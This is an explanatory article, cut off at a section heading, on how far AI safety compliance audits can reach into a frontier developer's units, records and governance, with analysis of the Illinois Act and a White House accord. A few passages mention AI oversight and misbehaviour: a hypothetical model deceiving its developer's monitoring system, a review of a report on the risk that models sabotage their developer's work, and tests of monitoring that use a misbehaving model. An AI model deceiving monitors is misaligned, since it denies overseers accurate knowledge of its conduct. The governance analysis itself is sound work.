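# Which Parts of an AI Developer a Safety Compliance Audit Can Reach

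## What a safety compliance audit is and why its reach inside a company matters

A safety compliance audit is an independent check of whether an AI developer does what it must do, or has promised to do, about the dangers of its models. These requirements, which auditors call audit criteria, may come from a law, an agreement, or the developer's own safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), general guidance from the international standards body ISO, lists laws, regulations and an organisation's own policies among the possible criteria, and an auditor may apply several kinds together.

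An audit's scope is its "extent and boundaries", according to ISO's 2015 vocabulary, as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary page *Audit scope*. The page notes that a scope generally describes physical locations, organisational units, activities and processes. A scope for an AI developer also needs to state the period it covers, since staff, models and reporting lines change within months.

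Usage of the term "compliance audit" varies a little. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, use it mostly for legal obligations and call a voluntary check against a company's own framework a "compliance review". The difference affects how formal the work is and how much confidence readers can place in it. It matters less for scope, because the auditor has to find the same people and papers. Homewood and colleagues also set aside adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework is good enough to contain the risks. A developer can therefore pass a compliance audit by fully following a weak framework.

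A model evaluation is a different exercise again: a test of how a model behaves. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio was studying the model. A compliance auditor looking at the same release would study the company: which tests its framework required, whether staff finished them before launch, and who approved the launch. The two can come out differently. A model may prove harmless although its developer skipped half the required steps, and a developer may complete every step for a model that later does damage. (Some writers use "evaluation" more broadly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply the word to organisations as well as models, and treat an audit as a combination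 of evaluating practices against standards and verifying particular claims.)

Until recently, the reach of such an audit was mostly theoretical. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks; developers mostly hired outsiders to test particular models and certify their security. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In September, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with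 employee-like access. NPR reports that no law yet requires third-party evaluations, which is consistent with the Illinois law only if compliance audits and model evaluations are treated as separate things. Once outsiders examine the company as well as the model, someone has to specify in writing which parts of the company they can access.

### The parts of a frontier developer

Organisation varies between AI developers, but most work relevant to safety happens in some version of the following places.

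| Part of the developer | What it does for safety | Records an auditor might want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and training | Builds the models, chooses data and methods, uses most of the computing power | Training logs, computing records, the history of each model version |
| Product | Puts models in customers' hands; sets filters, tool access and usage limits | Configuration history, monitoring alerts, user complaints |
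| Safety evaluation | Tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break the safeguards | Test results, methods, scoring rules |
| Information security | Guards the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and access to unreleased models | Access logs, incident reports |
| Legal | Interprets the requirements, reviews public statements, oversees what auditors receive | Advice, drafts, letters to and from regulators |
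| Internal audit | Checks the company's controls and reports to the board | Earlier findings, notes on whether managers fixed them |
| Chief executive's office | Makes or overrides release decisions; sets budgets and deadlines | Approvals, exceptions, escalation threads |
| Board committees | Oversee management and receive its safety reports | Minutes, briefing papers |
| Parent and sister companies | May own the hardware, employ the staff or control the money | Service agreements, shared policies |
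| Outside contractors | Supply data, hosting, security work or specialist testing | Contracts, access permissions, delivered reports |

Some developers have additional bodies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Homewood and colleagues name both as possible recipients of a reviewer's findings. Other developers lack some of the parts in the table. Internal audit, for example, is standard in listed companies and banks, but Gomez and colleagues wrote for AI developers that were still deciding whether to set it up. Internal auditors may be employees, staff of an outside provider, or a mix of the two. Their findings can help the compliance auditor, though outsiders may doubt the independence of a wholly in-house team.

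Checking a single requirement can easily take records from half the parts of the company listed in the table. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a new model until the safety evaluators have finished a set of tests and a named executive has signed off. The evaluators' files show which version of the model they tested and what they found. The training team's logs show whether anyone trained that version further afterwards. The product team knows which version customers received and which filters were switched on. The sign-off is in an executive's email, and if the executive waived a test, the explanation may be in the minutes of a board committee. An auditor who could read everything except the product team's records might assemble a file that looks complete but describes a different model from the one on sale.

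Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. An auditor can make this error by examining only the flagship model. Developers also keep unreleased research models, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and an auditor can learn little about these from good controls on the flagship. The same error can occur with security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or weight storage exposed, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

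The narrower audit has practical appeal. Gomez and colleagues divide internal audit work into three levels: the model, the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response), and governance (boards, committees, release decisions). They rate governance work as the cheapest and least disruptive, since it consists largely of interviews and document review. But an auditor who stopped there would learn only who is supposed to decide what. They cite the credit reporting company Equifax as a cautionary case. In 2017 its risk registers and incident policies were in good order, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers got in through them. Auditing only the model is also inadequate, because even thorough tests of its refusals do not protect its weights from theft.

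Brundage and colleagues base this argument on examples and on other industries, because hardly any audits of whole AI developers have been completed. Several of them work at METR and Apollo Research, organisations that assess AI models themselves. The paper also addresses a company's total risk, while a compliance audit checks only the stated requirements. If a requirement concerns one model, an audit scoped to that model may be adequate. Brundage and colleagues accept narrow audits if the auditor frames the conclusions in relation to the whole company.

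A wider audit also costs more. One rough estimate, offered with very high uncertainty, is $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit of one system lasting from a few weeks to a few months, and $1 million or more for a longer audit that includes company practices. Homewood and colleagues add the time of managers and lawyers, and warn that a review may take longer when the relevant information is scattered across many teams. So there are good reasons to leave some things out of an audit. Leaving them out becomes a problem when the limits are chosen to suit the company and the conclusion is worded as if the audit had covered everything.

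### Units, activities and records

Whoever sets an audit's scope has to decide which units it covers, and which of their activities and records.

"Unit" here means any part of the developer with its own staff, records or chain of command. A subsidiary with a thousand employees is a unit, and so is a six-person team that attacks the company's models to find their weaknesses. Whatever its legal form, a unit is relevant to the audit if its people do work governed by the requirements, or hold evidence of that work.

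Most units do some work that no safety requirement covers. An information security department guards model weights, but it may also issue door passes and replace lost laptops. A product team sets prices as well as safeguards. Including a unit in the audit therefore doesn't entitle the auditor to inspect everything it does, and an executive who objects that "the auditors want to see all of product" may only need a more exact description of the activities being audited. A loose description such as "model release" can also leave relevant work out of the audit, because staff in a unit that nobody listed can say in good faith that they took no part in it.

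Records determine how deep the audit goes. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information. Structural information, such as organisation charts, shows how a company means to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports and system documentation, shows how it puts its policies into practice. Operational information, which comes partly from interviews, shows whether staff follow those procedures. Technical information includes codebases and monitoring systems. Two audits can both list information security as covered but examine it at different depths. An auditor who reads only the access policy and the organisation chart can't tell whether anyone obeyed the policy. To find out, an auditor could compare the policy with the log of who opened the weight storage in March, then ask the engineers about entries that don't fit.

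The three decisions can have different outcomes within one department. The legal team, for example, belongs in the audit if it helped write the published framework, and so does that activity. Some of its records may still be closed to the auditor under legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers and material prepared for litigation. Because the privilege attaches to particular documents, the department stays in the audit, and the auditor can still interview its staff about matters that the privilege does not protect.

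### Exempting a unit and restricting how an auditor reads its records

An exemption is a claim that a whole unit lies outside the audit, so the auditor doesn't interview its staff, ask for its files or report on its conduct. A security protocol lets the auditor see material but restricts how, for example by requiring the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies. Companies can give the same reason for both, that the material is valuable or dangerous, and it is often a good reason.

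Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review of cloud systems and later exploited it to reach banking data that Capital One, an American bank, stored there. A ban on copying would not have helped much, since the insider only needed to remember the weakness. Other precautions on their list fit the case better and still keep the unit inside the review: vetting the reviewers, dividing the work so that no single person sees everything, and recording which files each reviewer opens.

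The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor receive access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may then impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, such as confidentiality duties, a requirement to read materials on the premises, and restrictions on taking notes and on copying, retaining or removing materials. These examples limit how the auditor reads the materials, but none exempts any part of the company from the audit. The list is open-ended, so a developer could devise stricter protocols, but a protocol that kept necessary material from the auditor altogether would conflict with the right of access.

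The same Act lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The auditor still receives the unredacted versions, so these concerns don't justify withholding information from the auditor.

The choice between exempting a team from the audit and restricting access to its files changes what the auditor can conclude. Suppose the requirements include protecting unreleased model weights, and the developer considers its security team's files too sensitive to share. Under a restricted-access protocol, the auditor reads the access logs on site, takes no copies, and reports whether the team followed the rules. Outsiders lose the ability to recheck the evidence, but they still get an independent finding. If the team is exempt, there is no finding on the weights. The auditor may not even know how much is missing, because only the exempt team could describe what the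 files contain. A general statement that the developer complied would then rely on the developer's word for that requirement.

Some arrangements fall in between. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Gomez and colleagues say the assurance came mainly from Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions, and much less from direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. Nobody exempted a unit, and the review was worth doing. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Still, a reviewer in that position relies heavily on the company's account of itself. A restriction presented as a security protocol effectively exempts a unit if the auditor can no longer judge the unit's conduct from evidence, as when the auditor gets one afternoon in a reading room with several thousand pages of logs.

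## What the law or agreement puts within the audit

The law or agreement that calls for an audit (its mandate) sets much of the scope before the audit begins. A mandate's reach depends on who must submit to the audit, which requirements the auditor checks, when those requirements start to apply, and whether any wording exempts part of the company. The Illinois Act spreads this information across several sections. The one-page White House accord omits much of it.

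### Who must submit to the Illinois audit

A "large frontier developer" must hire an auditor. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is a "person" who trains such a model or initiates its training. The developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

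The computing threshold affects which teams matter to the audit, because the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. Suppose the original run took 0.8 × 10^26 operations and a second team later used 0.3 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes this a frontier model, but an auditor who saw only the log of the original run would think it fell below the 10^26 threshold. A research model above the threshold counts even if it has never been released.

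The Illinois General Assembly defined "person" broadly, to include individuals, partnerships, corporations, committees and any other nongovernmental organisation or "group of persons acting in concert". The word "committee" probably doesn't put a board's safety committee under audit in its own right, because a developer is someone who trains a model or starts its training, and a safety committee's job is to oversee management. The long list more likely stops a developer from escaping the law by organising itself as something other than a company. Where the "person" is a corporation, its research lab, legal team and chief executive's office are all parts of it, so the auditor doesn't have to show that each separately counts as a developer.

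The duty may extend beyond the company whose engineers run the computers. A parent company that orders and pays for a training run might "initiate" it, and two firms that build a model jointly might be acting in concert. The Act contains no test for either term, so the outcome would depend on who made which decisions and could be disputed.

Affiliates have an odd position. The Act defines them by control, and they count towards the $500 million, but the audit clause does not name them. Take a lab that earned $60 million last year and belongs to a parent that earned $4 billion. The parent's revenue makes the lab a large frontier developer, so the lab must hire an auditor. The parent does not have to submit to the audit merely because it owns the lab. (The auditor may still need records that the parent holds, which is a question about access to evidence.)

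The Act gives the auditor a starting point for finding out who controls whom. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement lists everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer. If it is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%, so a publicly traded company's statement may list no owners.

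### No exemption for a kind of unit

The Act has several exceptions for particular risks or activities, but none exempts a unit of the developer. For example, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity and information already publicly available in much the same form. The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation, so a developer can give a model to outside testers without first publishing the report required for a new release.

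Such exceptions can narrow what the auditor checks within a unit. A team that builds a model for a federal agency might not have to assess the risks of the agency's lawful use of it. The team would still have to guard the unreleased weights as the company's framework describes, so the team stays in the audit.

The Act has no exemption for "security" or "executive" units, but that doesn't put every employee under audit. A payroll office will normally be outside the audit because its work is irrelevant to the requirements. An executive who wants to leave out the security team must argue that the team's work is irrelevant too.

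### The requirements of "this Section"

The Act calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The clause is in Section 10, "Frontier AI framework", which contains most, but not all, of the developer's duties.

| Provision | What it requires of a large frontier developer | Covered by the mandatory audit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10(a) | Write, publish, implement and follow a framework on ten subjects | Yes |
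| 10(b) | Review the framework yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Yes |
| 10(c) | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Yes |
| 10(e) | Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Yes |
| 10(f) | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Yes |
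| 15 | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | Only where the framework covers the same ground |
| 18 | File the disclosure statement and pay fees | No |
| 20 | Protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous reporting channel | Only where the framework covers the same ground |

Law firms summarise the audit clause differently. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also treat the whole Act as the standard. But DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits the audit to the section on frameworks, and both Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe its subject as the framework requirements.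 Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditors examine "model risks and mitigations", which sounds closer to a model evaluation than to a compliance audit.

The wording favours the firms that stop at Section 10. The drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant all of it. They did so in the whistleblower provisions, which protect an employee who reports a violation of "this Act", and even in the audit subsection, which gives the auditor unredacted versions of materials published under "this Act". But they described the auditor's task and required conclusion in terms of "this Section", and that choice was probably deliberate. "Framework requirements" is a fair shorthand but slightly too narrow, because an auditor who checked only the framework would miss Section 10's transparency reports, summaries on internal use and ban on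 misleading statements.

Section 17 is some evidence that the Illinois audit does cover incident reporting. It lets a developer satisfy the Illinois law by complying with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document. To qualify, the federal document must, among other things, require independent audits of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements equivalent to or stricter than those in Illinois. This condition makes most sense if the legislators believed their own audit covered incident reporting. They may have believed this because the framework has to deal with incidents, or they may simply have wanted more from a federal substitute. But the evidence is indirect, so it is a weak basis for enlarging a duty that another clause states plainly.

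A supporter of the wider reading could also point to the auditor's "detailed assessment" of internal controls. The Act doesn't define internal controls, so they might include whatever the company does to meet its incident and whistleblower duties. But the same clause mentions senior staff responsible for "such implementation", which DLA Piper takes to mean implementation of the framework, and this again points to Section 10.

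### Incident reports and whistleblower channels

Section 15 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has happened. Section 10 imposes overlapping but distinct duties to describe in the framework how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, and then to do what the framework describes.

Suppose engineers confirm at noon on a Monday that, outside any test, a model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If the company tells the state at noon on Friday, 96 hours later, its report is a day late under Section 15.

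The auditor would begin with the framework. If it commits the company to notifying the authorities by the legal deadline, the late report is a failure to follow the framework and therefore a deviation from Section 10. If the framework covers only detection, containment and investigation, the lateness is not in itself a deviation. The auditor would probably still find it, because the messages that show how staff handled the alert also show when they told the lawyers. A four-day delay might be evidence of a weak internal control. If the company had publicly claimed to report every incident on time, the auditor would also have to consider the ban on misleading statements, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

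Under either reading of the Act, the auditor would consult largely the same people and files, but the readings differ on what the auditor may conclude. Under the Section 10 reading, the auditor can describe the late report and what it suggests about the controls, but has no mandate to certify that the developer met its reporting duties in general.

In other cases the audit covers more than the reporting duty does. Unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights are stolen without anyone being hurt may have nothing to report under Section 15. The audit still covers the failure if the weights are unreleased, because the framework has to describe how the developer protects such weights from unauthorised transfer by employees or outsiders.

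The framework's ten subjects do not include whistleblower channels, but Section 20 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. It also bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, for certain disclosures. A developer might still describe its channel in the framework as one of its internal governance practices, and the auditor would then check whether it works as described. The attorney general would normally handle a claim that a manager punished someone for using it.

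Section 20 itself is outside the audit, but reports made through the channel may still be relevant to it. If a safety evaluator used the channel to complain that colleagues had skipped a required test, the complaint is evidence about compliance with the framework. The auditor may need to see it, with precautions to protect the evaluator's anonymity.

A developer and its auditor can agree to a broader audit than the law requires. The clearest agreement would name Section 10 as the mandatory criteria, add Sections 15 and 20 if both sides want them, and require a separate conclusion on each section. If the audit covers only Section 10, a published summary saying that the developer "complied with the Act" would overstate what the audit found.

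### Criteria that the developer writes itself

Section 10 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor can check each definite commitment in it. This gives the developer considerable influence over its own audit. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must address, including risk thresholds, safeguards, weight security, incidents, governance and internal use of models, but it mostly requires the developer to describe its approach to each.

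One of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess risks. One developer might promise that an outside laboratory will test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons before release, while another might write that it consults outside experts where appropriate. An auditor can check the first commitment by asking for a laboratory report on each model, but will struggle to identify anything that would breach the second. A developer worried about the audit therefore has a reason to promise less. Publication slightly discourages this, since critics can read the vague wording too, but the auditor has no mandate to fail a company for modest promises that still address the ten subjects.

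Frameworks also change. A developer must publish a material change with a justification, so an auditor can usually establish which version applied on a given day. Suppose a framework required outside review before every release until a new version dropped that step on 1 July. A release in May without the review was a breach, even if the audit takes place in November. The audit's scope should list the versions and their dates, because naming only "the framework" leaves room for a dispute about which version applies.

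The Act does not set the period that each audit must cover, so the parties have to write it into the scope, preferably leaving no gap between consecutive audits. The duty to have and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to retain an auditor every year begins on the same day, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. An auditor who started work in January 2028 would have only days of legally required compliance to examine, though many developers already have frameworks.

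### The White House accord

The voluntary document that six companies signed on 29 September 2026, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump signed it alongside executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It describes four "layers of controls and audits", and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the wording:

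- Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking.
- An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
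- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and will make sure that the company fixes what they find.

This mandate covers a broad range of activities, including training as well as deployment. The areas it lists (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats) are only examples. A research group that trains models but never deals with customers is clearly within its scope.

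The accord has the outside auditor assess the controls, the monitoring and the detection, but it does not expressly ask the auditor to judge whether the internal team is competent or whether the board committee acted on what it heard. The internal team and the committee are responsible for fixing problems, and the sentence about the outside auditor doesn't mention that task. A company could therefore plausibly argue that its auditor may examine the monitoring system but may not read the committee's minutes. Someone reading the accord generously could answer that controls do not operate "as intended" if nobody acts on the alerts. The Illinois requirements give an auditor a stronger basis for examining these matters, because the framework there must include internal governance practices.

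Because the commitment says "auditor or evaluator", a company might also hire a firm that tests models and call the commitment fulfilled, although the firm never looks at how the company makes its decisions. Such a firm might test the company's monitoring by running a misbehaving model under it and counting the alerts. The test would provide good evidence about the technology but reveal little about what the night shift does when an alert arrives.

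The accord does not set auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and does not require results to be published, as the National Law Review points out. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The company and the auditor it hires therefore largely determine the audit's scope by contract.

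The companies and the administration have since added some dates to the text. Officials met the companies on 3 December 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* relays what the White House announced. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by that day to review compliance with the accord. The auditors may therefore be under contract a month before the standards exist, so a contract signed in December would need a clause that brings the later standards into the audit.

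In September the auditor's job was to assess controls, but in December the White House said it was to "monitor model safety". If a contract copies the December phrase, the company has a better argument for limiting the auditor to its models and excluding its managers. The December list of companies also names SpaceX, whereas the September signatories included xAI. An audit's scope should give the audited company's full legal name and specify which company's board the committee belongs to.

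### Europe, the other states and the federal draft

California and New York, unlike Illinois, do not require an independent audit. Latham & Watkins compared the three states' laws in July 2026 and found their obligations otherwise very similar. California and New York both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, which the firm regards as a self-described policy commitment. Developers in both states must also follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer whose framework promises a yearly outside audit would break the law by skipping it.

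In the European Union, the AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides for external evaluation of the models themselves. The European Commission can also demand information from developers and examine models. Neither arrangement is a yearly compliance audit of the company by a firm it hires. The AI Act also requires conformity assessments for certain high-risk systems, which cover a particular system's documentation, risk management and monitoring after sale. Cooley compares the Illinois audit with these assessments and with the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act imposes on very large online platforms and search engines. A developer that also runs such a platform could be audited every year under the Digital Services Act by auditors who have no mandate over its frontier models.

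Vietnam's AI law, which Cooley also uses as a comparison, requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. There too, an auditor starts with a system and follows it to whichever units built it. An auditor in Illinois instead starts with the developer's duties, some of which, such as the ban on misleading statements, are not tied to any particular model.

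Two federal legislators, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, the government would license and oversee "independent verification organisations", which large frontier developers would retain to perform audits. DLA Piper reported on the draft in July 2026 and also noted a Virginia law, SB 384, that directs officials to study whether a similar system is feasible. Licensing would help establish who is fit to audit, but how far into the company an auditor may go would still depend on the criteria and definitions in the final text.

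The administration has shown little interest in such a statute and, according to Baker Botts, has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the group's announcement on 4 October 2026, the report is due by about the beginning of February 2027.

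Under the equivalence clause in Section 17, a federal rule could change the Illinois audit without an amendment to the state statute. Wilson Sonsini notes that the corresponding clauses in California and New York concern only incident reporting, while Illinois also expects a federal substitute to match its risk assessments and audits. The accord would be a poor candidate because none of its four layers requires incident reporting. If the state designated a federal document and a developer chose to rely on it, the auditor would have to take the criteria from that document and work out the scope again.

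### What the developers promise

A developer can also promise an audit in its own framework. A December 2025 assessment of developers' published frameworks gave G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, 90% for internal and external audit, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%. Anthropic's commitment covered only procedural compliance.

These percentages are scores for written promises, so 90% does not mean that auditors can reach nine-tenths of the company or that an audit has taken place. A company with a lower score might in practice let its auditors see more. The limit on Anthropic's commitment matters little here, because a compliance audit doesn't judge whether the promised steps are good enough. Someone interested in how safe the models are would still reasonably mark the commitment down for it.

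The scores are also a year old, and the accord has since added a promise that does not depend on any company's framework. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the accord, which commits both to an outside auditor or evaluator. G42 did not sign, so its commitment still depends on its own documents. Anthropic also plans to have embedded evaluators with broad access, but that access is not a mandate to check particular requirements, and the evaluators would still need a list of what the company was supposed to do.

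OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, is a recent statement of the company's procedures. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. An auditor could test this by listing every model that moved to a new stage during the year and asking for the review that preceded each move. The auditor would look at the research infrastructure and the company's own use of its models before getting to the product team.

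Other sentences in the post are harder to audit. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since "may" does not require any review, an auditor who found a decision that the group never saw could not call it a breach of that sentence. OpenAI also reports that it monitors frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. An auditor could disprove the claim about tools by finding one unmonitored internal deployment that uses them. To check "most", the auditor would first have to get a complete list of the settings from the company.

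From 2028, the Illinois audit could cover some claims in a developer's blog posts, even if the posts are not part of its framework. Section 10 of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. The audit could therefore extend to the people who draft and approve safety announcements, who may include communications staff.

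## Turning the requirements into a list of units

A law or agreement sets out what a developer has to do, but it rarely names the staff who do it. Someone has to work that out before the audit can start. The procedure has five steps:

1. List each requirement on its own line.
2. Find the process by which the company fulfils it.
3. Find every unit that performs the process, approves its results or can override it.
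4. Find the systems and records that show what happened.
5. Write down whatever the audit will leave out, with the reason.

Listing the requirements takes longer than expected because drafters pack several into one sentence. One of the Illinois General Assembly's ten framework topics is the review of risk assessments and of the "adequacy of mitigations" when a developer decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It contains four requirements: reviews of the assessments and of the safeguards before release, and the same two reviews before extensive internal use. An auditor who lists them as one item may tick it off after finding the release papers and never ask about internal use.

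Some commitments are too vague to show which people or teams an auditor should examine. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with them. The auditor can grade each commitment as the company wrote it, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. The company can translate its commitments into controls, meaning policies, processes or technical measures that an outsider can check. Or the company can describe each process at several levels of maturity and set a target level, which Homewood and colleagues think probably goes further than a compliance review needs.

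Controls are the most useful of these for finding units, because a control usually names somebody. In a mock example from the same paper, the aim is to keep a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after the model's release. The controls include two staff members who monitor the safety case, an escalation procedure for the on-call engineer, and a system for product managers to sort user feedback. These controls lead the auditor to at least three groups of people, even though the aim concerns a single document. The company or a firm it pays normally writes the controls, so the auditor should check that they cover the whole promise before relying on them.

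The power to override a process is easy to overlook. Written procedures describe how a release normally gets approved, and they may not mention the launch manager whose administrator rights let her switch off a filter without asking anyone. The auditor can ask staff who could have stopped a given release, and who could have gone ahead anyway. (Some of these people may work for a subsidiary or a contractor, which raises separate questions.)

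The search for records can also add units to the list. If the infrastructure team runs the servers that store the evaluators' logs, the auditor needs that team's help, though perhaps only an export of the logs and an hour with an administrator.

Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to describe every exclusion and the reason for it, such as resource constraints, inapplicability or denial of access. Readers lose nothing when the entry for payroll reads "no requirement applies", but an entry for weight storage that reads "the company refused access" means that a requirement has gone unchecked.

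The list also has to stay open to changes during the audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need to be free to adjust the scope as they go, since they may discover an important problem only halfway through. The contract should include a way for the auditor to add a unit partway through without renegotiating the whole job.

### Where to start looking

An organisation chart can be an incomplete basis for the list of units because it shows who reports to whom, which can differ from who decides. For example, a release committee that meets every week may not appear on it. Many people would still start from the chart because the company already has one, it takes an afternoon to read, and it keeps them from forgetting a whole department.

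Starting from a model or product works well for requirements about releases. The auditor picks one model, follows it from training to the customer, and identifies each unit that handled it. Homewood and colleagues list this kind of "walkthrough" as a source of evidence. The reviewer traces a workflow from start to finish and notes who is responsible for each step. A walkthrough makes a false account harder to keep up because each unit's records have to fit the next unit's. The method doesn't help with requirements that aren't about a particular model, such as the Illinois ban on misleading statements. It also works only if someone has told the auditor which models exist.

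Auditors who build the list from the requirements can justify every entry, for example when an executive asks why they want to see her approvals. But this takes time, and where the requirements are vaguely worded, the list will be vague too.

It is probably best to start from the requirements, then check the resulting list against the organisation chart and a walkthrough of one real release. Any unit on the chart that matches no requirement needs a written exclusion, and the walkthrough will usually turn up people whom nobody listed. To look for models that nobody mentioned, the auditor can compare the company's list of models with its computing records. A large block of computing time that belongs to no listed model needs an explanation. Brundage and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting. They warn that it is technically hard, and that auditors working at lower levels of assurance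 will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

### Who draws up the list

Either the auditor or the company could draw up the list. In certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems in an organisation, the company does it. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide by the audit firm Sensiba, tells organisations to draft a scope statement that describes the AI roles, systems and activities for review and names the relevant departments and locations. BSI, the British standards body, says that a company with a scope for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, needs a separate statement for AI, because the security scope does not automatically cover it.

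Microsoft describes its ISO/IEC 42001 certification by product. Independent auditors regularly examine Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and the certification covers how Microsoft manages the risks of developing, deploying and operating them. That scope makes sense for a customer deciding whether to buy Copilot, but the customer can't learn anything from it about a model that Microsoft trains for another purpose. And because Microsoft lists products rather than units, a reader can't tell whether the auditors spoke to the executives who approve releases.

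Public notices of a certificate can be even less specific. Anthropic (2025) described its certification under the standard as independent validation of "a comprehensive framework" for identifying and reducing the risks of its AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard and a date but no scope. Anthropic also lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, which directs users of its consumer products elsewhere. The certificate may cover more than the article does, but readers have to request the certificate to find out.

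A certificate covers only what its scope statement includes. For example, A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a software company, applies to the company's management system "as defined by the scope."

OpenAI also sets the scope of its security and privacy audits product by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is a grid of eight enterprise products and three audit programmes, with a tick wherever a product is in scope. Another OpenAI notice lists the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu as the services covered by its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The grid at least lets a customer see at once whether a product is in scope.

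Letting the company choose the units has some advantages. Its staff know which committees exist, and customers often want assurance about one product. But a company can put forward its tidiest product and leave the rest for another year. In a voluntary certification, this does little harm as long as people read the scope. In a compliance audit, however, the requirements determine what the auditor must reach conclusions about, and a company that picks the units can make some of those conclusions impossible.

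The Illinois Act doesn't say who sets the audit's scope. But it requires the auditor to report whether the developer substantially complied with all of Section 10, and an auditor whose contract covers only three products could not honestly do that. A workable arrangement is for the company to draft the list of units and for the auditor to check it against the requirements and make the final decision.

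### The argument for auditing the whole company

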